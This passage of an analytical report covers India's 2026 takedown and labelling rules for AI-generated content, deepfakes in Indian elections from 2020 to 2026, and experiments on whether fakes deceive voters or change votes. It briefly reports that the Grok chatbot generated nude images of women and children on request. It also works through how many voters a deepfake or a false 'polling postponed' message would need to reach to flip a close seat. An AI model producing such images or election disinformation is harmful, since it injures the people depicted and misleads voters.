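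An authorised official sends the platform a reasoned notice at 11 am. The platform must comply by 2 pm, the same timetable MeitY uses in its example of a deceptive video. Under the old rule, the platform would have had until 11 pm on Wednesday, eight hours before the polls opened. The Election Commission's instructions for parties and candidates also apply.

In October 2026 the Punjab and Haryana High Court held that when the government wants a user's content blocked, the user must receive a copy of its notice to the platform, according to LiveLaw's *Social Media Users Must Be Given Copy Of Govt Intimation To Intermediary* (2026). With a three-hour limit, the copy is unlikely to help anyone save a lawful post from removal, so it is mainly useful for challenging the decision afterwards.

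The scheme is weaker in two variations of this case. In the first, the forger reposts the candidate's genuine concession from the previous election with the caption "this morning". The video is unaltered, so it is not SGI and does not have to be declared or labelled. It is also hard to call it impersonation, because the man in the video is the candidate. His complaint would probably fall under the 36-hour limit, and only an order or official notice would shorten the deadline to three hours.

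In the second variation, the recording is genuine and new, and the candidate wants it removed because it is embarrassing. He can file the same impersonation complaint, which gives him a legal way to exploit the liar's dividend, the advantage people gain by dismissing real evidence as fake. The platform then has two hours to decide whether he is lying, and it could lose its safe harbour if it wrongly leaves the video up.

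In either case, a takedown applies to the content identified in the complaint or notice. Copies already forwarded on WhatsApp remain on people's phones.

### How the rules changed after the October 2025 draft

MeitY's October 2025 draft was mostly about labels. Vaishnaw said then that people were using prominent people's images in ways that affected their private lives. "It is important that users know what they are seeing," he said, according to Telangana Today.

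The draft rules required a label to cover at least 10% of the surface of an image or video, or to take up the first 10% of an audio clip. On a standard high-definition frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, that is a full-width band 108 pixels high. In a ten-minute podcast, the disclosure would have lasted a minute. The final rules require only a "prominent" label. This gives companies more freedom to design one that people will tolerate, but officials can't check compliance simply by measuring the label's size or length.

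MeitY also narrowed the definition. The draft covered any computer-made or computer-altered information that reasonably appeared authentic or true, which could include text, and it had none of the three exclusions. Under the draft, a photographer who brightened a wedding picture might have had to cover a tenth of it with a label. The draft already required large platforms to obtain a declaration, verify it and label the content, and it already banned removing labels.

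In other respects the final version is much stricter. It adds a list of prohibited SGI and shorter takedown deadlines, so people who responded to the consultation had no chance to comment on the three-hour limit.

One event between the two versions probably influenced the second. Around the turn of the year, X users discovered that Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the platform, would undress women in photographs on request. Some of the pictures showed children. On 29 December, according to The Wire, MeitY had warned all platforms that they could face prosecution if they failed to act against obscene content. On 2 January 2026, it wrote to X and demanded a report within 72 hours on what the company was doing about the Grok images.

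The Grok images exposed a weakness in the draft, because a label does not help a woman shown in a fabricated nude picture. She is harmed even if every viewer knows it is fake. Only refusing to make the image or removing it quickly would help her, and the final rules require both. X was also hard to classify under a scheme that separates tools from platforms, because it both made and published the images.

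The Grok scandal did not prompt the draft rules, which came out more than two months earlier. The IT Rules also already gave platforms 24 hours to act on complaints about nudity and morphed images. In its answers, MeitY attributes the amendment to rapid advances in AI and mentions fabricated intimate images among the harms, but does not mention Grok. The outcry over Grok most likely explains why a measure about labelling gained a list of prohibitions and a two-hour deadline, but it does not obviously explain why the three-hour limit covers every other kind of unlawful content.

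### Why some newspapers called the rules "proposed"

Two news reports from August 2026 could give the impression that the rules were not yet law. The New Indian Express' *Govt proposes three-hour deadline for takedown of unlawful AI content* (2026), published on 6 August, also described mandatory labels as a proposal in its summary. The next day, Singh (2026) wrote in *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content* that the three-hour limit would apply if the changes took effect and that the current deadline was 36 hours.

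Both reports were wrong, because the rules had been in force since 20 February. Prasada told the Lok Sabha that intermediaries, in IANS's words, "are now required" to act within three hours instead of 36. Hindustan Times' *Govt reduces 'unlawful' content removal deadline for social media firms* (2026) also described the change as already made, and a caption dated it to February. The reporters probably mistook the minister's description of existing rules for an announcement of new ones. Singh even mentions that the "final rules" had dropped the 10% label, which is inconsistent with their still being a proposal.

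### Drafts since February

A real draft from 2026 may have added to the confusion. On 30 March MeitY proposed a second round of amendments to the IT Rules, and on 21 April it added a change to the labelling of SGI. Labels on visual content would have to be continuous and clearly visible "throughout the duration of the content", according to Deccan Chronicle. ThePrint notes that a notice shown only in the opening seconds of a video would no longer be enough. MeitY extended the comment period to 7 May.

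Under the proposal, someone who wants to misuse a labelled video could no longer remove the label by trimming the first few seconds, and anyone who starts watching halfway through would still see it. But the proposal applies only to visual displays. A cloned voice would still need only a disclosure at the start, which is just as easy to cut off.

The same draft would require intermediaries to comply with MeitY's advisories, clarifications, codes of practice and similar documents. In August an official said the ministry might bring this part into force separately, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026). As of early December 2026, both this proposal and the one for a continuous label still seem to be drafts.

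The power to issue binding advisories could matter more than the label. Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026) describes a December advisory in which MeitY called on platforms to share government takedown notices with the users affected. Sharing the notices would protect users, and under the draft platforms would have to comply. They would also have to comply with an advisory that imposed stricter duties on political deepfakes, which MeitY could issue without amending the rules again.

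## How have AI fakes been used in Indian elections?

On 7 February 2020, the day before Delhi elected its assembly, the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), which governs India under Modi, circulated two videos of its Delhi president, Manoj Tiwari, to reach more voters. He appeared to speak English in one and Haryanvi, a form of Hindi from the neighbouring state, in the other. A communications firm had taken genuine footage of Tiwari speaking Hindi, added an impersonator's voice and redrawn his lips to match. Sahoo (2026) notes in *A Critical Political Economy of Campaign Deepfakes in Indian Elections* that scholars have written little about official party deepfakes.

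Vice reported the case ten days after the vote. A BJP official told Vice that the videos went to 5,800 WhatsApp groups and reached about 15 million people. The second number is hard to believe, because a WhatsApp group could hold at most 256 people at the time, so 5,800 groups could hold fewer than 1.5 million. Fifteen million is also roughly the number of registered voters in all of Delhi.

By the state elections of late 2023, people were also making fakes to hurt the politicians they showed. In Madhya Pradesh, fact-checkers debunked a video in which Mayawati, leader of the Bahujan Samaj Party, appeared to announce support for the BJP, and then another in which she appeared to ally with Congress, according to The Quint's *Spread Disinformation, Form Narratives*. Outlook Business's *Deepfake Elections* reported that hundreds of thousands of voters in Telangana received a fake video of a serving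 minister urging them to vote against the state's government. That figure is uncertain because nobody can reliably count the recipients of a privately forwarded clip.

### The 2024 general election

India voted in seven phases between 19 April and 1 June 2024. Much of the AI content that drew attention was campaign material that parties released openly. In Tamil Nadu, the governing Dravida Munnetra Kazhagam (DMK) authorised a digital version of its former leader M. Karunanidhi, who died in 2018. Its rival, the AIADMK, posted an AI-generated audio message in the voice of Jayaram Jayalalithaa, who died in 2016, according to *Indian Election Was Awash in Deepfakes* on Schneier on Security. In West Bengal, the Communist Party of India (Marxist) released an AI video of Buddhadeb Bhattacharjee, an 80-year-old former chief minister too ill to appear in public, according to New Lines.

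Voters also received phone calls in which an AI imitation of their local representative discussed local issues. BJP workers approached AI startups about WhatsApp videos that would mention the government benefits a particular voter had received and ask for that person's vote. Divyendra Singh Jadoun, who makes such material commercially, told Index on Censorship that it replaced the slow work of filming a leader's message to each party member. He said his firm turned down requests for abusive content but doubted that every agency did.

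Some of these fakes can mislead voters even when the politician has consented. Most people in Tamil Nadu know that Karunanidhi is dead, so they know he did not record the speech. But someone who answers the phone to a familiar voice has no such clue and may believe their representative is calling.

Some fakes were meant to deceive. In April, videos circulated in which the actors Aamir Khan and Ranveer Singh seemed to criticise Modi and support Congress. Reuters counted more than half a million views in about a week, and both actors complained to the police. A bigger legal row followed a video in which the home minister, Amit Shah, appeared to promise an end to reservations, the quotas in education and public jobs for disadvantaged castes. The clip was a cheapfake, made by cutting an old speech about quotas for Muslims, though many people called it a deepfake. Delhi police opened a case and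 arrested a Congress social media organiser in what became the best-known "deepfake" prosecution of that election.

*Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 37 people in India, including political consultants, influencers, lawyers and fact-checkers, conducted in June 2024, just after the vote. It sorts the AI depictions they described by whether the AI was obvious or hidden, and whether the depiction praised or attacked its subject. Creators mostly wanted to persuade rather than deceive. They often made the AI obvious, with a label or a cartoonish style, because a realistic attack could bring a police case or lose them clients. The journalist Nilesh Christopher told the researchers that people had expected a "scorched earth future" but got voter outreach and memes.

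This is good evidence about professionals with reputations to protect, but weaker evidence about anonymous forgers, who have less to lose and are less likely to agree to an interview. Consultants also have a reason to describe their own work as harmless.

A fake that seems obvious can still mislead people, particularly after others repost it without the satirical context. In June 2024, Chowdhury reported in *Meta Platforms Littered With Political Deepfakes Under The Garb Of Satire* that official party pages and unofficial allied pages were full of deepfakes of opponents, often presented as satire. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had promised in April to label AI content, but Chowdhury found no labels on these posts.

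### How much of the 2024 material was AI?

The Misinformation Combat Alliance, a group of Indian fact-checkers, set up the Deepfakes Analysis Unit in March 2024. Members of the public send suspicious audio and video to its WhatsApp number. Staff review each file and, if they suspect AI, run it through several detection programs. When at least three programs indicate AI manipulation, the unit consults outside forensic experts and then publishes a report. Raina, who heads the unit, wrote in *Year of elections* that it had received hundreds of different files, most of them videos. During the election the unit saw "fewer deepfakes", more videos with synthetic audio tracks, and many cheapfakes.

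This finding can make AI seem rarer than it was, because Raina's team classes real footage with an AI voice as a cheapfake if nobody has used generative AI on the picture. If that voice convincingly imitates a candidate, the clip is a deepfake in the ordinary sense. It may also be the most useful kind for a forger, because detection programs struggle with synthetic speech that has music or noise behind it. So the unit's finding is that full visual fakes were scarcer than expected and that forgers preferred to fake the sound.

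The unit sees only what people send to its tipline. It misses still images, which it doesn't accept, and fakes that nobody doubts. But people tend to send it files that look like AI, so even a complete tally of its submissions would not show what share of the content Indians watch is AI-generated.

Kiran Garimella, a researcher at Rutgers University, came closer to measuring that share. About 400 volunteers in villages gave him over a million items from more than 1,000 WhatsApp groups. He examined roughly 2,000 that WhatsApp had tagged "forwarded many times" between August and October 2023. He reports in *Generative AI and Political Discourse* that fewer than a dozen, or under 0.6%, were recognisably AI-made. They included pictures of a futuristic railway station passed off as the new one in Ayodhya and a video of a muscular Hindu monk making hateful remarks about Muslims.

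These volunteers were not a representative sample, and the data end six months before the election. Garimella also identified AI content by eye, so the true number could be higher, especially for text, where he found none. He gave BusinessWorld a similar estimate during the voting, saying that "maybe 1%" of the content his team had seen was AI-generated (*'Cheapfakes', not deepfakes, spread election lies in India*). Fact-checkers told the same outlet that most of the false pictures and videos they found were crude edits or real footage with a false description.

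Garimella's explanation for the low figure is convincing. The BJP already had a large organisation for making and spreading political messages on WhatsApp. Its strength is distribution, so cheaper production does little for it. In 2019 its polling-booth organisers, known as WhatsApp *pramukhs* (chiefs), passed material from a state office down to village groups. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes how one message could reach tens of millions of people within hours through these nested groups.

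His sample of viral messages is likely to include a viral fake, but it misses nearly all of the personalised AI outreach that campaigners were buying in 2024. A voter has little reason to forward a video that greets them by name, and a phone call is just as unlikely to appear in the sample. The sample would probably also miss a false message sent separately to a thousand people.

Better samples of group chats are possible. *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp* (2025) draws on messages that 3,500 users in Uttar Pradesh donated from 5,953 groups. The researchers picked ten districts at random and then ten villages in each. The data run from October 2023 to June 2024, covering the whole general election. But the researchers accepted only groups with more than five members, donors could presumably withhold groups they were ashamed of, and one-to-one chats remain inaccessible.

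Nobody has a full count of AI fakes in Indian elections, because WhatsApp cannot tally fakes in encrypted messages. WhatsApp has limited forwarding to five chats at a time since 2019, and to one chat since 2020 for messages that people have already forwarded many times. These limits slow genuine messages as much as fakes.

An analysis of 1,536 news articles from January to June 2024 found 62 separate cases involving AI, according to DGAP, a German foreign policy institute. The cases include beneficial uses as well as deception, and the list depends on what reporters noticed. The count shows that AI was widely used, but it doesn't measure how many voters encountered it.

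### When the party is the publisher

On 19 November 2024, the day before Maharashtra voted, audio clips circulated that seemed to tie the opposition politicians Supriya Sule and Nana Patole and a police officer to election fraud. The BJP's official X account was among those that posted them. Fact-checkers judged the audio to be AI-generated, but it had spread widely by then, according to Countercurrents in *Electoral Disinformation Thrives in an Unregulated AI Landscape* (2025). Many people probably voted before they heard any correction.

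On 10 September 2025, two months before Bihar's state election, the Congress party's Bihar branch posted a 36-second AI video on X. In it, Modi dreams of his late mother, Heeraben, who scolds him for using her name to win votes. The BJP complained, Delhi police opened a case, and within a week the Patna High Court ordered the video's removal. The clip was labelled as AI and its dream scene was unlikely to be mistaken for news footage, so critics objected more to its taste and its use of a dead woman than to deception. Congress said it had shown her no disrespect.

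Days later, the BJP's Assam branch posted a very different AI video. It showed Muslims filling airports and historic monuments, which the BJP presented as Assam's future without the party in power. OECD's *AI-Generated Video by Assam BJP Sparks Communal Tensions and Legal Action* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, records that Congress complained to the police that such videos promoted enmity and misinformation. SabrangIndia, a site that campaigns against religious hatred, argued that viewers could mistake the realistic crowd scenes for documentary evidence.

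Most viewers probably understood that the video was a prediction. As with the Grok images, a label would not have resolved the complaint, because the harm came from what the video implied about millions of real people. The publisher was also easy to identify in both 2025 cases, whereas forgers are usually hard to trace.

Bihar voted on 6 and 11 November, and the BJP and its allies won easily. During the campaign Modi told BJP women organisers to beware of opponents' use of AI, although both main parties were using it. No count of AI fakes in Bihar is as detailed as those for Assam a few months later, and the closest figures are national. *BOOM Annual Report 2025* (Chowdhury, 2026) says the fact-checking organisation BOOM published 1,067 fact-checks on all subjects in 2025, and that the share involving AI doubled to 20%, or about 210 items. The size of the increase suggests that AI fakes became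 more common after 2024, though fact-checkers choose what to check and may favour striking deepfakes.

### The state elections of 2026

Assam, Kerala and Puducherry voted on 9 April 2026, and Tamil Nadu and West Bengal followed later that month. These were the first large elections after MeitY's rules on AI-generated content took effect on 20 February.

The most detailed record of AI fakes is from Assam. In February the state BJP posted an AI video showing the chief minister, Himanta Biswa Sarma, shooting at pictures of Muslim men, with the caption "No Mercy". The party deleted it after an outcry. According to *Assembly Polls 2026* (Rizwan, 2026), Sarma defended the video as "symbolic", and the Supreme Court told petitioners to go to the state's High Court. Other fakes targeted Gaurav Gogoi, who led the Congress campaign. One showed him singing Pakistan's national anthem, and another placed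 him beside the head of Pakistan's army.

The Foundation Diaspora in Action for Human Rights and Democracy (DAHRD), a Dutch campaign group, examined over 2,400 posts on Facebook, Instagram and X from November 2025 to early April 2026. BOOM (2026) reported that the group judged at least 432 of them to be probably AI-generated, with 45 million views in total. It classed 31 of these as deepfakes of Gogoi, some posted by accounts in the BJP's name. The other AI posts included memes, slideshows and invented young women who talked to the camera about Assamese identity.

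Most of the views went to Politooons, an Instagram account that pushed the BJP's themes. Its 102 posts drew 40.2 million views, or about 394,000 each. The remaining 330 posts averaged around 16,000, so most of them reached a modest audience. One person can also account for several views, and many of the viewers may live outside Assam. DAHRD's figure of 400 million for the "combined reach" of 273 accounts is more than ten times the state's population.

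The share of AI posts depends heavily on the sample. It was about 18% in DAHRD's 2,400 posts. According to The Quint, a separate DAHRD report on three months of the campaign found just over 150 AI posts among 8,635, or less than 2%. Neither number is an estimate of the share an ordinary voter in Assam sees. The published engagement figures also contain an error, because BOOM gives "more than 100,000" likes for all the AI posts but 4.57 million for Politooons alone.

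DAHRD campaigns for minorities and strongly criticizes the BJP. Opposition supporters in Assam also spread fakes. A fabricated bulletin, made to look like it came from the news channel Aaj Tak, claimed that a leaked intelligence report predicted a BJP defeat, according to Factly's *A deepfake video is being shared as an Aaj Tak report* (2026). The Assam Congress used AI visuals on its official Instagram page. No comparable count exists for pro-Congress accounts, so it is unclear how uneven the traffic was between the two sides.

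In West Bengal, Rizwan found a mix of old and new methods. An AI-generated "CCTV image" showed a former BJP member of parliament at a rival party's office. A video said to show security forces beating people during the campaign was real footage from Bangladesh, as the vehicle's number plate revealed. An AI-altered clip had the chief minister, Mamata Banerjee, telling an official that the situation was getting out of hand. The clip also included footage said to show federal police convoys, and reports of their deployment were true.

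In Tamil Nadu, the film star Vijay addressed several constituencies at once by hologram, and the DMK offered a chatbot trained on its policy documents. An AI video also depicted C. N. Annadurai, the DMK's founder, who died in 1969. The Observation Post, a newsletter, says the video was part of the DMK's publicity, while other accounts say it asked people to vote for Vijay's new party, a rival of the DMK.

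In Kerala, the BJP, Congress and the Left all used AI-generated videos, according to OECD's *AI-Generated Videos Used to Manipulate Voters in Kerala Elections* (2026). That summary is AI-written and gives no number. The most concrete Kerala example in Rizwan's survey is a fairly mild one, a fake behind-the-scenes picture of Modi holding coconuts under a tree, apparently meant to suggest that his campaign scenes were staged. It still carried Google Gemini's visible watermark. In Puducherry, the best-known machine in the campaign was a humanoid robot named Nila that went door to door.

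The Quint's *AI Videos Spread Unchecked During State Elections, Defying Labelling Rules* (2026) describes a keyword search for unlabelled material across four of these elections. Its fact-checkers found 19 AI-generated videos from January to April that neither the people who posted them nor the platforms had labelled. Official accounts of the BJP, Congress and the DMK had shared several. Some only advertised a manifesto or a new heritage listing. Because the search was for unlabelled videos, it can't show how often people complied, and MeitY's labelling duty did not apply to videos from before 20 February. The search does show that large, easily identified publishers ignored the requirement.

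### Women in politics

Fabricated sexual images are the oldest use of deepfakes, and there is reason to expect them in Indian politics. In 2018 somebody put the face of the journalist Rana Ayyub, a prominent critic of the BJP, into a pornographic video that spread on WhatsApp. Ayyub later wrote that she had become more cautious about what she posted. Her case did not involve an election, but the same method would work on a candidate, and the attacker's whole aim may be to make the candidate say less.

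Most publicly documented election fakes of women are of other kinds. Forgers falsely linked Mayawati to alliances and Sule to a conspiracy, and made Banerjee appear to admit weakness. In Assam in 2026, a woman standing for a regional party complained to the authorities about a fabricated video of her, and DAHRD documented fakes of Gogoi's wife, who was not a candidate.

The counts above may miss many sexualised fakes, because they come from fact-checkers, volunteers' group chats and public posts about politics, which are all poor places to find them. Fact-checkers publish corrections for people who might believe a fake, but a correction does little for the target of a pornographic one. A candidate may also prefer to have the fake removed quietly than to see a news story about it. Chungong told the AI summit in Delhi that political deepfakes affect women disproportionately, but he gave no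 figure for India, and none seems to have been published.

### What the Election Commission tells parties to do

The Election Commission of India, which runs national and state elections, issued its first direction on deepfakes on 6 May 2024, after two of the general election's seven phases were over. It told parties not to publish deepfakes on their social media accounts, to remove any within three hours of learning about them, and to warn those responsible. MeitY adopted the same three-hour limit for platforms nearly two years later.

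A second advisory, on 16 January 2025, told parties to label AI-generated and AI-altered campaign material. It did not fix the size of the label. The Commission did that on 24 October 2025, shortly before the Bihar vote and two days after MeitY had proposed the same size in its draft rules. The current requirements for parties and candidates are:

- The label must read "AI-Generated", "Digitally Enhanced" or "Synthetic Content" and cover at least 10% of the visible area, at the top of the screen for video. For audio it must fill the first 10% of the running time, according to The Morung Express' *ECI asks Bihar parties to disclose if campaign content is AI-generated*.
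- The caption or metadata must name whoever was responsible for generating the content.
- Parties may not publish or forward unlawful content that misrepresents a person's identity, appearance or voice without consent in a way likely to mislead voters, as Deccan Herald reported.
- They must remove misleading AI content from official accounts within three hours of noticing it or receiving a report.
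- They must keep internal records of all their AI-generated material so that the Commission can check it, according to Business Today's *ECI mandates clear labelling of AI-generated content in political campaigns* (2025).

The consent requirement is hard to apply to dead leaders, who cannot consent. The advisory applies to all elections "until further orders", so the 10% minimum still seems to bind parties, although MeitY dropped it from its own rules in February 2026.

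The penalty for a party that disobeys is much less clear. The advisory requires it to take the content down but sets no fine. The Commission can reprimand the party, ask the police to act, or invoke the Model Code of Conduct, which binds campaigners by convention rather than by statute. Under the Representation of the People Act, a candidate who knowingly publishes a false statement about a rival's personal character commits a "corrupt practice", for which a court can cancel the result. But that requires a petition after the election and proof linking the fake to the candidate, their agent or somebody acting with their consent. A party can avoid both this law and the three-hour rule for official accounts if the fake appears on an anonymous page that supports it.

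When he announced the 2026 elections on 15 March, Chief Election Commissioner Gyanesh Kumar said officers in every state would watch for deepfakes and, where necessary, have content removed or police cases opened, according to Telangana Today's *EC warns against AI deepfakes while announcing Assembly poll dates* (2026). Five weeks later, the Election Commission of India stated in *General Elections and bye-elections 2026* (2026) that officials had acted on more than 11,000 posts. It also repeated the labelling duty and the three-hour limit for platforms.

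The total of 11,000 posts covers breaches of the code, threats to public order and false stories about the voting process, with or without AI. It also counts rebuttals and clarifications alongside removals. The Commission did not publish a breakdown, so the number of AI fakes it removed could be large or very small.

In Assam, DAHRD listed 119 alleged violations, of which it considered 84 serious and traced 15 to Sarma's personal account. According to BOOM's report, none led to a public takedown, warning or penalty, and the 31 Gogoi deepfakes stayed online without any notice. The shooting clip was the only video that disappeared, and the account that posted it probably deleted it. DAHRD decided for itself what counted as a violation, and the Commission may have disagreed or acted privately. But the two sets of figures don't contradict each other, because officials could have dealt with thousands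 of posts by ordinary users across five elections while leaving a chief minister's account alone.

The Commission could settle much of this by inspecting the records it ordered parties to keep and publishing how many AI items each party made, labelled and withdrew. Seven more states are due to vote between February and December 2027, and intelligence agencies have already warned of AI-generated videos of top politicians, particularly in Punjab, Uttar Pradesh and Manipur (Nanjappa, 2026, *Deepfake threat looms over 2027 assembly polls; agencies flag UP, Punjab, Manipur*).

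## Do deepfakes change votes or weaken trust?

Experiments can measure how fakes affect the people who see them, which counts of fakes cannot. Researchers show a fake to some people chosen at random and something else to the rest. Such experiments can test three causal claims in the officials' warning: that fakes make people believe something false, that the false belief changes how they vote, and that the spread of fakes makes people doubt genuine material and the institutions behind it.

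### Do people believe what they see?

The first experiment on this borrowed its design from an Indian hoax, in which somebody cut the ending from the child-safety film behind the country's kidnapping panic. Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick, of Loughborough University in Britain, used a video that BuzzFeed had made as a warning in 2018. In it, a fake Barack Obama crudely insults Donald Trump before the comedian Jordan Peele appears and reveals that he is supplying the voice. In their study, published in 2020, they showed 2,005 British adults either the whole video or one of two clips without the reveal, which lasted 4 and 26 seconds. They then asked whether Obama had ever called Trump that name.

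About 15% of those who saw the shortest clip said yes, compared with 16% of those who saw the longer one and 17% of those who saw the full video. These differences are too small to mean anything, so the cut versions deceived no more people than the full video, which revealed the trick. But the cut versions left more people unsure, with 35% to 37% answering "I don't know", compared with 27.5% after the full video. No group watched something unrelated, so it is unclear how many would have said yes anyway. A milder insult might also have been easier to believe.

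Anyone can slander a politician without AI, so the more useful comparison is between a fake video and the same lie in another form. Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025), in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, made this comparison with 5,750 Americans. They worked with a professional actor and industry partners to create deepfakes of Senator Elizabeth Warren in invented scandals, and gave other participants the same stories as text or audio. About 42% believed the video, 44% the audio and 42% the text, according to the summary *Are Deepfakes More Influential Than Other Forms Of Disinformation?*

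WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* rightly calls a deception rate above 40% alarming, but the videos were no more deceptive than written lies. The journal version came out in 2025, but a version of the paper dates from 2021, so the deepfakes were made with much older software than people use now.

Amateurs can produce similar effects. For *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream*, researchers in Ireland asked a first-year undergraduate to make deepfakes of Irish politicians quickly with online tools, and gave him no training. They tested the results on 443 people, comparing them with text and synthetic audio. The videos gave some viewers false memories of the invented events. But they were not consistently more effective than text, according to PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*.

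Cheapfakes can mislead people too. In *Beyond Credibility*, Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025) showed each of 802 Austrians one of four social media posts about Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. One post carried an authentic video, another the same video with a false caption, and the other two a cheapfake and a deepfake supporting the same false claim. Participants found the cheapfake and deepfake hard to believe, but both still left people believing the claim. People can apparently dismiss a clip and still absorb its message, so studies that only measure whether a video looks real to viewers could miss its effect.

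The most recent of these experiments used publicly available tools, and viewers did far worse at spotting the fakes. Amacher, Banner and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security*, showed 632 Americans a short video of a real or AI-generated speaker arguing for or against a fictional housing measure. Afterwards the researchers told everyone that the video might be a deepfake and asked whether they thought it was. Of those who had watched a synthetic speaker, 58.7% thought the video was real and only 16.4% identified it as fake. Across both kinds of video, 56.5% of participants guessed "real". If the groups were about equal in size, roughly 54% of those who watched a real person thought so, which means the fakes passed as real at least as often as the real videos did.

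The experiment shows that people can no longer rely on their eyes to spot AI video. But its speaker was unfamiliar and argued about housing, so viewers saw nothing false about a real person. They might not believe a recording of a politician they know saying something out of character.

### Does the false belief change a vote?

Amacher and colleagues also asked participants how they would vote on the measure, before and after the video. They found no significant difference between real and synthetic videos and concluded that deepfakes influence opinion as effectively as real media. Their design cannot support that conclusion. Every group watched a video, so perhaps neither kind had much influence. They also recorded the size of each change in opinion but not its direction, so a shift away from the video's position counted the same as a shift toward it.

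The best evidence on how long any effect lasts comes from a 2021 experiment by Michael Hameleers and three colleagues, described in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026). They surveyed more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands three times within a week. Americans saw either a genuine speech by the Democratic leader Nancy Pelosi or a fake in which she sympathised with the rioters who had stormed the Capitol. Dutch participants saw either a genuine video of Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, or a fake in which he delivered an anti-immigrant tirade.

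Most viewers were suspicious of the fakes, but their opinion of the politician still fell, especially if they had supported that politician before. Nobody's views on the riot changed much. A fact-check made people believe the video even less but did not restore their opinion of the politician. That drop in opinion had mostly faded by the end of the week.

On this evidence, a fake released a month before polling would have little effect by election day, while one released the night before might still influence people when they vote. But the participants saw the clip in a survey, without party workers repeating it or the politician denying it on television, and either could change how long the effect lasts.

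An experiment with 2,085 people contradicts the American finding that the medium makes no difference. Fake videos of a scandal damaged an innocent politician and lowered voting intentions, while the same story in text did not. A journalist's fact-check greatly reduced the harm and sometimes removed it. Sexual deepfakes can also reduce support for a politician without deceiving anyone about policy. In a study of 1,904 Americans, an explicit AI image of an invented politician in a mock social media feed lowered participants' ratings of the politician's competence and their willingness to vote for them.

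Surveys of people's willingness to vote don't measure how they actually vote, and much larger experiments on real campaigning suggest that voters are hard to influence. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, cite a review of 49 field experiments in the United States, in which campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on the choice of candidate in general elections. In another trial they cite, campaigners sent 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 adverts each over eight months, and turnout changed only slightly. A deepfake may work differently because, unlike most adverts, it supplies false information and hides its purpose. But it would have to be far more persuasive than ordinary campaigning to make a large difference.

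### How many voters would have to believe it?

In a two-candidate constituency with a million votes, a candidate leading by 10,000 would lose if 5,001 supporters switched to the rival, because each switch takes a vote from the leader and gives one to the rival. In general, about *M* / (2 × *b* × *v*) of the leader's supporters would have to see a deepfake for it to reverse the result, where *M* is the margin, *b* is the share of viewers who believe the deepfake, and *v* is the share of believers who switch.

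The 42% who believed the Warren videos is a reasonable starting point for *b*, but probably a high one, because survey participants have to watch what they are shown. Nobody has measured *v*, so the table uses two values, 1 in 100 and 1 in 20. The 1 in 20 figure is generous given the advertising experiments.

| Winning margin | Switchers needed | Leader's supporters who must see it, if 1 in 20 believers switches | The same, if 1 in 100 switches |
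|---|---|---|---|
| 48 votes | 25 | about 1,200 | about 6,000 |
| 1,000 votes | 501 | about 24,000 | about 119,000 |
| 10,000 votes | 5,001 | about 238,000 | impossible |
| 100,000 votes | 50,001 | impossible | impossible |

"Impossible" means that the leader does not have that many supporters. The margin of 48 votes is the actual 2024 result in the parliamentary seat of Mumbai North West. A fake could plausibly have reversed a result that close, but so could rain, a broken-down bus or an ordinary rumour. Changing the government would have been much harder, because Modi's alliance won 293 seats and would have had to lose 22 of them to fall below the 272 needed for a majority.

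A fake can also discourage the leading candidate's supporters from voting. Each one who stays at home reduces the leader's margin by only one vote, so overturning a margin of 10,000 requires 10,001 of them, but they do not have to change their minds about anyone. If 42% believed a message that polling had been postponed, and half of those stayed at home, about 48,000 of the leader's supporters, fewer than one in ten, would have to see it. Such a message is a much more practical way to steal a close seat than an invented scandal, and officials can correct it more easily if they hear about it in time.

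The calculation gives the total effect of the lie, only part of which is due to AI. If a typed rumour would have convinced 42% of the same people, the deepfake added no votes. A deepfake adds votes only if it reaches more people than the rumour would have, or convinces people who would not have believed the text.

### Do fakes make people doubt what is real?

Vaccari and Chadwick concluded that deepfakes may do more damage by causing uncertainty than by deceiving people. Their participants rated their trust in political news on social media on a four-point scale. The cut clips made people more uncertain, and uncertain people trusted such news less. But this loss of trust was only 0.015 of a point, and the direct effect of watching a fake was, if anything, slightly positive. The combined effect was about a hundredth of a point. The researchers did not assign uncertainty at random, so people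 who were unsure about a video may have differed in other ways from those who were not.

That only weakly supports Vaishnaw's claim that deepfakes attack trust in institutions, which he said include the family. None of these experiments measured trust in relatives, courts, the police or Parliament, and an experiment with a single clip cannot show how years of deepfakes affect a society.

The liar's dividend is easier to test because it requires only a true story and a false denial. In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno ran five experiments with a total of 15,287 American adults. Participants learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians had said something offensive or embarrassing. The scandals were mostly presented as text, but two experiments also used video. In the main experiments, the politician then either did not respond or falsely claimed that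 the story was fake. Some denials stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, while others blamed political opponents.

After a written report, false denials based on general uncertainty raised support for the politician by 0.19 to 0.24 standard deviations, and those blaming opponents raised it by 0.15 to 0.21. In one experiment, the share of people who opposed the politician fell from about 44% to between 32% and 34%. False denials mostly failed to raise support when the evidence was on video, except in a November 2022 experiment, where blaming opponents raised it by 0.14 standard deviations. General trust in the media did not fall.

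These results do not support the most pessimistic version of Oláh's forecast, in which people stop believing anything. But Schiff and colleagues collected their last data in November 2022, before realistic AI video became common. People may have trusted video mainly because they thought it was hard to fake.

Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, tested this again with 182 German participants in early 2024. Each participant watched genuine footage of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech and was told that the politician was allegedly drunk. They then read either the politician's apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the two politicians scored 4.39 and 4.07 when they claimed a deepfake, and 2.97 and 3.01 when they apologised. The false claim also made participants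 more likely to judge the footage technically manipulated. Trust in the media was about the same in both groups.

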